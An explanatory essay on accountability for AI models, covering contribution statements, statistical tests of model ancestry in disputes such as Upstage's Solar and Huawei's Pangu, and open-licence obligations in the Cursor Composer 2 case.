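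Even a model's genuine authors may have no control over its release. Many journals follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* requires an author to make a substantial contribution, help to write or critically review the paper, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for the work. The approval requirement makes this accountability much fairer, because researchers do not become authors of a version they have refused to approve. Credit for an AI model does not guarantee that the person credited approved its release, as Heron's doctoral student might have found.

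An author's promise is also narrower than what people want from AI developers. ICMJE asks authors to make sure someone investigates and resolves questions about a paper's accuracy and integrity, but not to answer for what readers do with the findings.

Linking blame to credit may encourage people to hide their involvement, and this objection has the most serious practical consequences. The stranger who altered Heron is already anonymous. If claiming credit made an organisation liable, the foundation might stop publicising its grants, the volunteers might use pseudonyms, and the startup might stop naming its sources. Victims would then find it harder to learn what happened. The LAION scandal may already have led developers to disclose less.

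Scientists call hidden contributions ghost authorship, and Kiermer and colleagues condemn it because nobody can hold an unnamed person to account. A rule that penalised only those who took credit for an AI model would reward contributors for hiding their involvement.

### Separate statements of contribution and responsibility

Most of these problems become smaller if responsibility depends on what a party did, whether or not it claimed credit. Staying silent would then do less to protect a party from blame. Someone would still have to record who did what, and scientific publishing offers a way to do this.

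*Credit and Recognition for Contributions to Data-Sharing Platforms* recounts that in the late 1990s, Drummond Rennie and colleagues proposed replacing authors with "contributors" and "guarantors". Contributors would take responsibility for their own part of the work, while guarantors would also oversee and check the whole. Hundreds of journals now use a related system, CRediT. It defines fourteen kinds of contribution, including methodology, data curation and funding acquisition, according to *Documenting contributions to scholarly articles using CRediT and tenzing*. CRediT describes what people did but does not determine who counts as an author. Kiermer and colleagues recommend that at least one member of a team also take responsibility for the quality and integrity of the published work.

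A similar statement for Heron could credit the university group for the method, the volunteers for the data, the foundation for the money, and the student and the startup's engineers for the training. A separate part could state who had the power to stop the release, who tested the model for misuse, and who would deal with complaints. CRediT's categories would need some changes because they describe work on a paper. Its funding category, for example, covers obtaining money, so it would credit whoever applied for the grant and leave out the foundation.

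Naming someone in advance resembles Thompson's proposed remedy for the problem of many hands. He would appoint people to watch for faults in how an organisation works and to make or recommend changes, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they neglect the job. He recognises the irony of solving the problem by adding more people. He wants these overseers to be independent and knowledgeable, but admits that the two requirements can conflict, because people who know an organisation well often have friends there.

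The parties might write such statements to suit themselves. Heron's startup could declare that whoever alters the model bears all the responsibility. Cobbe and colleagues similarly describe AI service providers using contracts to cast themselves as mere "processors" under European data protection law, who act on a customer's instructions and have fewer duties. The EU's highest court has consistently put the facts ahead of the contract. A statement about a model should likewise be treated as evidence that others can challenge.

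Scientists' record on authorship suggests that good rules will not be enough. Kiermer and colleagues describe a search that found authorship guidelines at 145 American research universities. Only 61 explicitly linked credit with accountability, and only 59 told researchers to meet to discuss authorship.

The stranger who altered Heron would be harder to reach, because he never wanted credit and would be unlikely to sign a statement. A host could privately check the identity of anyone who uploads a voice-copying model, much as Cobbe and colleagues suggest that AI services could check their customers. The stranger could then remain anonymous to the public but be traceable after a fraud. However, such checks would burden hobbyists whose projects are harmless, and others might go elsewhere, as Civitai's users did when they moved thousands of banned models to Hugging Face.

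## How can a disputed model ancestry be tested?

On 1 January 2026, Ko Seokhyeon, who runs the South Korean company Sionic AI, accused a rival, Upstage, of copying a Chinese model. Two days earlier, Upstage had unveiled Solar Open 100B, a language model with 102 billion weights, according to the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026). Ko wrote on LinkedIn that Solar derived from GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. His main evidence was a similarity of 96.8% between certain weights in the two models, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

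Upstage was one of five teams in a government project to build Korean AI models, and the project required each team to develop its model "from scratch". In an ordinary commercial dispute, Upstage would have risked little more than embarrassment, because fine-tuning an open-weight model is common and usually legal. The project's first evaluation was due to start on 5 January, and one team would be eliminated. Ko complained that a suspected copy had entered a project "funded by taxpayers' money", according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*.

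### Why a similarity of 0.99 meant so little

Ko had compared the models' LayerNorm weights. A language model passes numbers through dozens of layers, and LayerNorm weights rescale those numbers along the way. They come in lists, which in Solar and GLM have 4,096 entries each. Ko measured how alike the lists were with cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow and looks at the angle between the two arrows. A value of 1 means that they point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. The formula multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the two arrows:

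cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Suppose one model's list is (1.0, 0.9, 1.1, 1.0) and another's is (0.9, 1.1, 1.0, 1.0). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives 3.99. Each list, treated as an arrow, has a length of √4.02, so the cosine similarity is 3.99 / 4.02, or about 0.99. The score is nearly perfect only because every number is close to 1, even though the lists rise and fall in different places.

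Pearson correlation removes this problem by subtracting each list's average before comparing them. Both averages are 1.0, which leaves (0, −0.1, 0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1, 0, 0). The products now add up to −0.01, and dividing by 0.02 gives −0.5, which means the two lists that seemed 99% alike tend to move in opposite directions.

Real LayerNorm weights have the same problem, because developers usually start them all at 1.0 and most stay positive during training. Ko's own company, Sionic AI, showed this in a later reanalysis, *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. The reanalysis compared Solar and GLM with INTELLECT-3, which another developer had openly fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air, and with Phi-3.5-MoE, which Microsoft developed independently.

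| Pair | Relationship | Cosine similarity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM | Disputed | 0.94 to 0.99, depending on the layer | About 0.01 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM | Known derivative | About 1.0 | About 1.0 |
| Phi and Solar | Independent | About 0.99 | About 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM | Independent | About 0.99 | About 0.02 |

Solar's cosine similarity to GLM was about the same as its similarity to Phi, a model nobody suspected Upstage of copying. The correlation between Solar and GLM was also typical of unrelated models. Sionic AI then compared every layer of Solar with every layer of GLM, in case Upstage had inserted a layer and shifted the numbering. It again found no match.

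The reanalysis removed the evidence against Upstage but did not prove that Upstage was innocent. LayerNorm weights make up only 0.0002% of the model by Sionic AI's count and 0.0004% by Upstage's. The figures probably differ because each layer has two lists of these weights and Sionic AI counted one. INTELLECT-3 was also an easy case, since fine-tuning had left most of its LayerNorm weights unchanged in the later layers. If someone had trained GLM for much longer or reset these weights, the correlation might have been much lower. Sionic AI concluded that LayerNorm weights alone can't establish whether one model derives from another.

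### Upstage's training records

Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, responded to the accusation the next day with a public session at the company's office. Kim argued that any two language models would have similar LayerNorm weights, and compared Ko's method to opening two English dictionaries and pointing out that their contents were alike. He also disclosed training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that developers save at intervals during training.

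The records were better evidence than the statistics because they bear directly on where the weights started. A model trained from random weights predicts text very badly at first and improves slowly, whereas one trained from a finished model's weights predicts well almost immediately. Someone could fake a log, but faking the checkpoints would be much harder because it would require a series of working models that progress plausibly from random weights to the final ones. However, the records were shown in a one-afternoon presentation, which is not an independent audit.

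Ko apologised on 3 January for "raising suspicions without rigorous verification", according to Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention*. He accepted that cosine similarity was not enough to show that the models shared weights. Before apologising, he had also argued that Upstage used most of GLM's training code without saying so. Kim replied that the major developers don't publish their training code, so nobody could have reused it.

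Even if Ko had been right about the code, he would have shown only that Upstage owed Zhipu credit. A developer can borrow a model's code and design and still train its weights from random numbers. Whether that should count as "from scratch" is a separate question, which the government funder should answer before the competition starts.

South Korea's science minister called the debate a sign of a bright future for Korean AI. That seems generous, since the public learned about Solar's origins only because a competitor made a bad argument on LinkedIn and the accused company chose to open its records. Venture Square notes that there is no agreed procedure for verifying such claims. *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions* (Yoo, 2026) includes the scrutiny of national AI projects among the issues that the apology left open.

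Upstage's next model shows why "from scratch" needs a careful definition. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), about 2.3% of its weights were initially copied from the first Solar. Upstage disclosed this reuse of its own work, so nobody was wronged. But 2.3% of the model's 250 billion weights is nearly six billion, more than many complete models have. If those weights had come from Zhipu, the funder would have had to decide whether 2.3% was too much, and a test of the wrong part of the model could have missed them.

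### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen

An earlier dispute, in China, never reached a clear result. On 30 June 2025 Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a language model it said it had trained from scratch on its own Ascend chips. Within days, a group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), lists six authors. But Zhang (2025), writing for the Chinese business site TMTPost, describes a single unnamed author who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

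Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning it has many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and uses only some of them for each word. Qwen2.5-14B has no such sub-networks. HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen2.5-14B into Pangu by copying parts of it to make the experts and then continuing to train. The allegation was technically plausible because Alibaba had openly done this with one of its own models.

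HonestAGI's method uses the weights that control attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to the others. Every layer has four tables of these weights. For each table, Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the weights are spread. They plotted the values from the first layer to the last, which gave four curves per model, and correlated the curves of different models. For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models they compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

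This was a better argument than Ko's because correlation removes the shared average and the twelve-model comparison gives some idea of what is normal. The curves also stayed nearly the same in several models that developers had openly derived from others, including Alibaba's upcycled model.

The method has weaknesses, though. It reduces millions of weights to one number per layer, so each curve has only a few dozen points, and two smooth curves can easily correlate by chance. Some pairs within the Qwen family scored as high as 0.9, which makes 0.927 less unusual than the typical range suggests. Yoon and colleagues also acknowledge that the curves partly reflect a model's design, so two developers who made similar choices might get similar curves. Twelve models are too few to tell how often that happens.

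Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim on 5 July, saying it had not built Pangu by continuing to train another company's model, as The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports. By then HonestAGI's analysis had disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy survived.

Critics also found a copyright notice in Huawei's code that named Alibaba's Qwen team. In *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, Zhang Yushuo (2025) reports that Huawei said it had used portions of code from other open-source models and marked them as their licences required. The notice is good evidence that Huawei borrowed code, which it admits, but weak evidence about where the model's weights came from.

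Someone claiming to be a Huawei insider then anonymously published an account accusing the Pangu team of copying rival models. Testimony from a confirmed team member might be the best evidence of all, because that person could know which weights the training started from. But the public can't check what an anonymous author was in a position to know, so this account would need supporting documents.

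The claim that Huawei started from Qwen's weights therefore remains unproved. The statistical evidence is suspicious enough to deserve an answer, and it is much stronger than the evidence against Upstage. Huawei could probably settle the matter by releasing early training checkpoints, but neither Yicai nor The Decoder reports that it has released any.

### A test for weights

*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) describes a more careful way to compare weights. The method removes what all trained models have in common before looking for a match, which avoids Ko's mistake.

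The test uses the fact that each block of a modern language model adds a correction to the numbers it receives. The block calculates this correction with two tables of weights. The first, W_in, turns the incoming numbers into a larger set, and the second, W_out, reduces that set to the original size. The test has four steps.

1. Multiply the two tables to get a single square table for each block, M = W_out W_in.
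2. Subtract the part of M that other trained models share. In practice, M tends to develop large values of the same sign along its diagonal, whoever trained it. The tester averages the diagonal entries and subtracts that average from each of them. For example, if M has rows (−1.0, 0.2) and (0.1, −0.8), the diagonal average is −0.9, and the remainder has rows (−0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.1).
3. Compare the remainders from one model with those from the other by cosine similarity, match up the blocks in the way that gives the best total, and average the results. Models that share an ancestor should score near 1 and unrelated ones near 0.
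4. Score the original model against several models that are known to be independent. Call the suspect related only if it scores higher than all of them.

The multiplication in the first step also counters a simple disguise, which is to shuffle the order of a copied model's internal units. Shuffling can leave what the model does unchanged, but a direct comparison of the weights would then fail. M stays the same because multiplying the tables adds up the contributions of all the units, whatever their order.

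Thakur and Khoury tested the method on small models they had trained themselves, so they knew each model's history. It perfectly separated models that had been fine-tuned, compressed or pruned (had some of their weights removed) from independent ones. It also correctly sorted ten public models, three that descended from Meta's LLaMA-2 and seven that only shared its design.

These are good results on a limited sample. The language models in the main experiment had about 30 million weights, thousands of times fewer than Solar. The test also requires both models to have the same number of layers and the same width, so it would not work if someone had changed either.

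A less obvious limit of the fourth step is the number of independent models available for comparison. If a suspect scores higher than seven of them, the probability of that happening by chance could still be as high as one in eight. Lowering it to one in a hundred would take 99 independent models of the same shape, and far fewer may exist for a large model.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) addresses the shortage of comparison models by simulating them. Its tests generate artificial copies of each model that would be as likely as the original if the two models had started from separate random weights, then check whether the real pair is more alike than the copies. The tests identified every related pair among 210 pairs of public models. Their probabilities are exact only if certain assumptions about how the developers designed and trained the models hold. A second version can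 handle deliberate disguise, but its probabilities are not exact.

### A test for outputs

Outsiders can't run weight tests on a model that a company keeps on its own servers, because they can only send it text and read its replies. Similar replies are poor evidence of ancestry, since independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and one derived from it. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to avoid this problem by using the order of the training data.

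Language models memorize recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones. Most developers shuffle their data into a random order before training. If another company's model memorizes the examples in a pattern that matches the original developer's order, the match is very hard to explain except by descent from the original model.

Suppose a developer, Alice, suspects that Bob's chatbot runs on her model.

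1. Alice takes a random sample of passages from her training data and looks up when her model saw each one.
2. She finds out how probable Bob's model considers each passage. If his service doesn't report probabilities, she can estimate them from its replies.
3. She subtracts the scores that an unrelated model gives to the same passages, because some text is easy for any model to predict.
4. She ranks the passages by the adjusted scores and by their position in her training, and calculates the correlation between the two rankings.
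5. She works out the p-value, which is the probability of getting a correlation at least this strong if Bob's model were independent of hers.

Even if Bob trained his own model on exactly the same documents as Alice, he would have had no reason to shuffle them in the same order, so shared data alone wouldn't count as evidence of shared ancestry in this test.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this on more than 40 models that others had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo, two families whose developers published the training data in the order it was used. The base models had one billion to 12 billion weights. In all but six cases, the p-value was around one in a hundred million or lower. The correlations were tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1 when the researchers tested the base models on their own training data. Alice therefore needs a large sample. The researchers used 100,000 tokens (words or pieces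 of words) for the Pythia models and five million for the OLMo models.

The test gave much weaker results for three of the smallest Pythia derivatives, but fine-tuning had made those models considerably worse at predicting text. Someone could evade the test by damaging a model this way, but they would be left with a bad model.

The test also found a mistake in Pythia's records. One widely used version was supposedly trained on a dataset with the duplicates removed, but the order of the text it had memorized matched the other version of the dataset (p = 10⁻⁶⁰). A published training history can therefore be wrong even when the developer has no motive to mislead.

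Testing ancestry is much harder if Alice can't query Bob's model and has only text it generated, such as social media posts. One method counts phrases that the text shares with different stages of her training data. With 640,000 tokens from an unmodified Pythia model, the typical p-value was 0.3, which is too high to count as evidence. It fell to 0.002 only with 6.4 million tokens.

Alice can do better if she retrains the last part of her model several times with the data in a different order, and checks whether Bob's text fits her original unusually well compared with the retrained versions. On tiny experimental models, this worked with 320 tokens. On an OLMo model with seven billion weights, 640 tokens gave a typical p-value of 0.0014, but it was above 0.06 in a quarter of the trials.

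The main difficulty is that only Alice can run the test, because only she knows the order of her training data. Ko and HonestAGI, the accusers in the disputes over Solar and Pangu, were third parties and could not have run it. Zhipu and Alibaba could have, if they had kept their records.

*Stemma*, by Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), describes a test that needs no training records. It uses multiple-choice questions that the original model gets wrong in ways that unrelated models rarely do, and checks whether the suspect model makes the same mistakes. In 770 comparisons, the test found 87.8% of the related models when the researchers set it to wrongly flag 1% of the unrelated ones. Choosing the questions requires access to the original model's internals, which anyone has if the model is open-weight.

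### Telling the parent from the child

Most of these comparisons give the same result in both directions, so they may show that two models are related without showing which came first. Release dates usually help, but a company can release a model long after training it, and two models derived from the same base can look as if one was derived from the other.

Witness Overlap, a method by Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), uses a third model from the same family, the "witness", to test which of two models is the parent of the other. If the models were points on a map, one child might be a mile east of the parent and the witness, a second child, a mile north of it. From the parent, the directions to the two children are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. From the first child, the parent is to the west and the witness to the north-west. Those directions are 45 degrees apart, so their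 cosine similarity is 0.71. The model with the lower cosine similarity is probably the parent.

The method works better on real models, which have billions of dimensions instead of two, because developers who fine-tune the same model for different purposes nearly always move it in almost unrelated directions. Li and colleagues measured the similarity across 176 language models in 16 families and found that it averaged 0.02 from the parent and 0.55 from the child. The method identified the parent correctly in 95.3% of cases with one witness and 99.4% with every available witness. Two older methods were correct in 77% and 74% of cases.

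The method gives wrong answers when the two children have changed in similar ways, or when the witness has changed much more than the child in question. Nearly half of the errors came from one family of very small models. The method also assumes that the models are already known to be related. Li and colleagues used the parents that uploaders had declared on Hugging Face as the correct answers. They didn't test the method against people trying to hide a model's origin, which is when it would matter most.

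### Nemotron and Qwen

Academic researchers mostly test methods on models with simple histories. In a Cisco and VAIL study, Chang and colleagues examined a more complicated commercial family, Nvidia's Nemotron. According to Nvidia's documentation, some Nemotron models started from Qwen weights, some from Meta's Llama, and some from Nvidia's own. The researchers tested whether two different fingerprints would agree with that documentation.

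Cisco compared the weights of 184 models. VAIL ran 1,159 models on fixed inputs and compared the patterns in their scores for possible next words. For each Nemotron model, both groups counted how many of the most similar models were Qwen models. Cisco used the 15 most similar models and VAIL used the 100 most similar.

| Documented base of the Nemotron models | Average Qwen share of neighbours, by weights (Cisco) | Average Qwen share of neighbours, by outputs (VAIL) |
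|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% (22 models) | 28.1% (27 models) |
| Nvidia's own | 11.9% (9 models) | 20.4% (10 models) |
| Llama | 0.0% (6 models) | 3.9% (9 models) |
| *Qwen's share of the whole catalogue* | *12.0%* | *14.9%* |

Both methods ranked the three groups in the order expected from the documents. When the researchers randomly shuffled the group labels 100,000 times, an ordering this clear hardly ever appeared (p = 0.00001 for Cisco and 0.00002 for VAIL). Traces of Qwen therefore remained after Nvidia's further training and renaming.

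The models in the row for Nvidia's own weights were no closer to Qwen in their weights than expected by chance, but they seemed somewhat closer in their outputs. Nvidia has used Qwen models to generate training data, which might explain the difference, but Chang and colleagues say it could also come from the choice of models in the two catalogues or from the small sample.

Individual models also vary widely around these averages. In VAIL's results, the Qwen share ranged from 0% to 54% for Qwen-based models and from 1% to 38% for those with Nvidia's own weights. In Cisco's results, both groups ranged from 7% to 33%. A Nemotron model with a Qwen share of 20% could therefore belong to either group. The study is good evidence that ancestry leaves traces across a family, but its neighbour counts could not establish the ancestry of any particular model.

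### Distillation

Weight tests can't detect distillation if the student model started from random weights, because it inherited none of the teacher's. Thakur and Khoury included distilled students in their experiments and defined them as unrelated to their teachers. By that definition, their test classified the students correctly. But a company that passes a weight test has only shown that it didn't copy the weights. It may still have trained its model on a rival's answers.

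A model can start from one company's weights and be trained on the outputs of another company's model. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B by training Alibaba's Qwen weights on outputs from its own R1 model. A test that compares weights should link the result to Qwen, though its style of reasoning may well resemble R1's.

American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have accused Chinese companies of distilling their models without permission. These accusations are harder for outsiders to judge than Ko's. Anyone could download Solar and GLM and repeat his calculation, which is how people found the mistake so quickly. But the American models' weights are private, and the best evidence of distillation is probably the accuser's records of who sent which requests. An outsider has to trust those records or find an auditor who can inspect them.

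Similar outputs won't settle a dispute over a model's ancestry. *Forty Questions* (2026) identifies language models from their one-word answers. Among the models it compared, Palmyra X5, sold by the American company Writer, and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B were each other's closest match. Writer has not named a base model for Palmyra X5, but *Forty Questions* doesn't conclude that either model derives from the other. Writer's service also seems to add its own text to users' questions, which could change the answers.

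### What counts as proof

Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), who built the tool *modelDNA*, consider a false accusation the worst mistake an ancestry test can make. Their tool compares a model's weights with those of known base models and gives no firm verdict when the evidence is moderate. They also show every score next to the scores of unrelated pairs of models, because people had argued for days about HonestAGI's score of 0.927 without knowing what score was ordinary for unrelated models.

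In its main trial, *modelDNA* found the right parent for all 13 derivatives and reported no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. With so few comparisons, the true rate of false matches could still be as high as 3%. The tool also reported no match for SOLAR-10.7B, an earlier model that Upstage had openly built by adding layers to an existing design, so a failure to find a parent doesn't prove that a model has none.

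Even a test with a low error rate can produce many false accusations if it is run on enough models. Suppose a company uses a test as accurate as *Stemma* on 1,000 models, of which ten descend from its own. It would find about nine of the ten but also flag about ten unrelated ones, so more than half of its accusations would be wrong. A positive result is much stronger evidence if there was already a good reason to suspect that model, such as a leftover file name or a former employee's testimony.

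Many methods declare two models related when a score passes a fixed threshold. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, criticise this because nobody knows how often the verdicts are wrong. Their method produces a short list of possible ancestors that should include all the true ones at a chosen confidence level. When they hid two real ancestors among 50 candidates, the list contained both in 96% of trials and had 2.1 names on average. This helps an investigator decide where to look. But the guarantee is mainly about not missing a real ancestor, and an accused company will care more about the chance that the list includes a model that isn't an ancestor.

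A very low p-value from the palimpsest test is probably as close to proof as statistics can get. It almost rules out coincidence, provided that Alice shuffled her data and didn't invent the order afterwards. It doesn't show whether Bob took the weights directly or got them through someone else, or whether the licence allowed him to use them.

Cisco's rules for labelling a model's ancestry are stricter than any of these tests. They require official documentation naming the parent, verification of the checkpoints, or an authoritative third-party analysis, and they do not accept statistical similarity alone. That standard is sensible for a public accusation but too strict for deciding whether to start an investigation. *AttnDiff* (2026), which proposes another fingerprint, similarly recommends human review of the results and legal rules that account for their statistical nature.

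Testing can be unnecessary if the developer admits the ancestry, as the makers of the coding model Composer 2 did when they confirmed that they had built it on Kimi K2.5. Otherwise, the best evidence is usually logs, early checkpoints and a record of the data, like those Upstage produced. Developers have reasons to keep these records private, including trade secrets and the risk of copyright claims, but they could show them to an independent auditor. Kuditipudi and colleagues also suggest that a developer could release the order of only some of its training data, such as the Wikipedia articles, which would be enough for others to run the palimpsest test. Either approach works only if the developer saved the records during training.

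## What do open licences require, and who can enforce them?

Tests and training records can show whose weights a model started from, but not whether its developer had permission to use them. That depends on the licence, in which the owner of a work lets other people use it on certain conditions. In March 2026 a dispute arose over whether Cursor could leave Kimi's name out of Composer 2, its coding model. Nobody contested for long that Composer 2 derives from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

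### What the licences require

Many open models come with a software licence that is older than modern AI, such as MIT or Apache 2.0. The MIT licence lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the work if every copy includes the copyright notice and the licence text. Apache 2.0 also requires people to mark the files they have changed, and it gives users a licence to any patents that contributors hold on their contributions. Neither licence restricts what people may use the model for.

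Stable Diffusion 1.x came with CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, a licence designed for AI models. It bans a list of uses, including harming minors, harassing people and giving medical advice. Anyone who passes on the model or a derivative must make these bans an "enforceable provision" of their agreement with the recipient. The licence defines derivatives broadly enough that a student model distilled from the original's outputs would inherit the bans.

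Meta's licence for Llama 4, from April 2025, has more to do with Meta's commercial interests. Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for a separate licence. Anyone who distributes Llama or a product containing it must display "Built with Llama". Anyone who uses Llama or its outputs to improve another model and then releases that model must start its name with "Llama". Meta's acceptable use policy bans various harmful uses and denies companies based in the European Union the rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text.

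| Licence | Notices | Name to display | Banned uses | Terms for derivatives | Warranty and liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Copyright notice and licence text | None | None | Keep the original notice | Disclaims both |
| Apache 2.0 | Licence text, existing notices and a note in changed files | None | None | Keep the notices; new terms allowed for one's own changes | Disclaims both, as far as the law allows |
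| CreativeML OpenRAIL-M | Much like Apache 2.0 | None | A list in the licence | Pass on the same bans | Disclaims both, as far as the law allows |
| Llama 4 | Licence text and Meta's copyright notice | "Built with Llama", and "Llama" in the names of derivatives | Meta's acceptable use policy | Pass on the licence | Disclaims both; the user must cover claims against Meta that arise from their use |
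| Kimi K2.5 | Same as MIT | "Kimi K2.5", for large commercial products | None | Same as MIT, plus the display rule | Same as MIT |

The notice conditions in MIT and Apache 2.0 apply when someone passes on a copy. A company that runs a model on its own servers and sends users only the answers has not passed on a copy. It can therefore take an MIT-licensed model, rename it and sell access without mentioning who made it. OpenRAIL-M closes this gap by counting a hosted service as distribution. Moonshot's display rule also closes it, but only for large businesses.

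### Composer 2

Cursor is a coding tool in which AI models write and edit software. Its developer, the American startup Anysphere, launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. The launch post called the model "frontier-level" but did not name Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2*, by cozypet, points out that the charts comparing Composer 2 with its rivals also left out Kimi K2.5.

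The post attributed the improvement to Cursor's first "continued pretraining run", which means further training of an existing model on a large amount of text. A specialist would have known from this that there was a base model and wondered which one it was.

A developer soon found Kimi's name in a model identifier, the label that tells a server which model to run, in Cursor's API. The name proves little by itself, because anyone can type a label, but Cursor had no obvious reason to put another company's name on an unrelated model.

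According to deepakness in *Cursor dodged the huge bullet about Kimi K2.5*, several Moonshot employees then posted that Cursor had not asked them for a licence, and later deleted the posts. Moonshot's terms allow commercial use, though some of Cursor's critics claimed they banned it. Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), written for the earlier Kimi K2, lets anyone sell the model and adds only one condition to the MIT text. If a commercial product or service uses the model or a derivative, and has more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, its user interface must "prominently display" the name "Kimi K2". K2.5's licence has the same clause with that model's name.

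Cursor almost certainly exceeded the revenue threshold. Reports at the time put its revenue at more than $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month. If Cursor had no permission beyond the public licence, it should have displayed Kimi's name in the product.

On 20 March Moonshot congratulated Cursor from its official account and said that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses, under "an authorized commercial partnership" (reproduced in Willison, 2026). A public licence doesn't prevent the owner from offering someone different terms, so a private agreement could have released Cursor from the display rule.

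The statement doesn't say when the companies made the agreement, whether Cursor itself signed it, or whether it waived the display rule. The employees who complained may not have known about a deal with Fireworks, or the companies may have settled the terms after the complaints. Either way, Moonshot was the company with the right to object, and it had decided not to.

Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that it was "a miss to not mention the Kimi base". Days later, Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) named Kimi K2.5 as the base model. It also named Fireworks as the partner that ran the model during reinforcement learning, training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

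Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, told critics that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 had gone into the base model. That is a poor measure of how much credit Moonshot deserves, since Cursor could not have done its own training without a model to start from. Test scores are more informative, though they depend heavily on the test:

| Test | Kimi K2.5, run by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, reported by its developer | Composer 2 |
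|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | Not available | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

Cursor's training improved the model on CursorBench, a set of tasks from the work of Cursor's own engineers. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing bugs, Composer 2 scored less than one point above the figure Moonshot reported for Kimi. Both companies seem to deserve substantial credit.

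### Permission and candour

Cursor may have complied fully with its agreement and still misled its customers. It owed compliance to Moonshot, which could waive its own rule but could not decide for Cursor's customers that they had no interest in knowing what they were paying for. Some customers wouldn't have cared, but a company with a policy against Chinese models would have.

A developer can also disclose publicly which model it used and still break a licence. A large company without a private agreement would be in breach if it named Kimi K2.5 in a blog post but not in its product. A startup below Moonshot's threshold may lawfully say nothing about Kimi in its product, although it should probably tell a customer who asks.

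Cursor's choice of base model later became a political issue. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China published a joint report on American companies, including Cursor's developer, that use Chinese models. The committees warned that a model can be "adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" without anyone disclosing its origin. In *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*, Constantin (2026) says Cursor may now drop Chinese models because of the geopolitical risk.

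IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb and DoorDash told the investigators they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. For companies like these, the public licence may be the only legal relationship with the model's maker.

Moonshot has since tightened its terms in the licence for Kimi K3, which came out in July (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). A business that sells access to models must now reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates have made more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months. The old threshold was $20 million a month, so the new one is a twelfth of that, though it applies to fewer kinds of business. Counting affiliates also makes it harder for a group to avoid the rule by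 having one subsidiary alter the model and another sell it. Willison notes that Moonshot calls K3 "open weight", not "open source".

### How often the terms get lost

Composer 2 attracted attention because Cursor is well known. Two audits by overlapping teams at Queen's University in Canada suggest that licence terms often disappear unnoticed.

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) followed models from Hugging Face into software projects on GitHub. They took 9,112 models with more than 20 likes, searched GitHub for their names, and analysed the code to confirm that each project loaded the model. They used a table of rules to check whether the project's licence was compatible with the model's. Of the 362,424 links between models and projects whose licences they could classify, the rules flagged 128,568, or 35.5%, as conflicts.

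In 85% of the flagged links, the model had an AI-specific licence, such as Llama's, and the project had a permissive one, such as MIT, which requires little more than notices. The other conflicts make up only about 5% of all links. Two older sets of rules, which weren't designed for AI licences, flagged 1.1% and 3.2%. The headline figure therefore depends mostly on the judgement that an application must carry the AI licence's terms even if its own code has a different licence.

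That judgement is right for a project that includes a copy of the model, but many projects instead use code that downloads it from Hugging Face. The MIT licence on such a project covers its code, while the user gets the weights from the original page under the model's own terms. The 35.5% is therefore evidence of how often someone who reads only the application's licence would miss restrictions on the model it uses, but it doesn't measure how often developers break the law.

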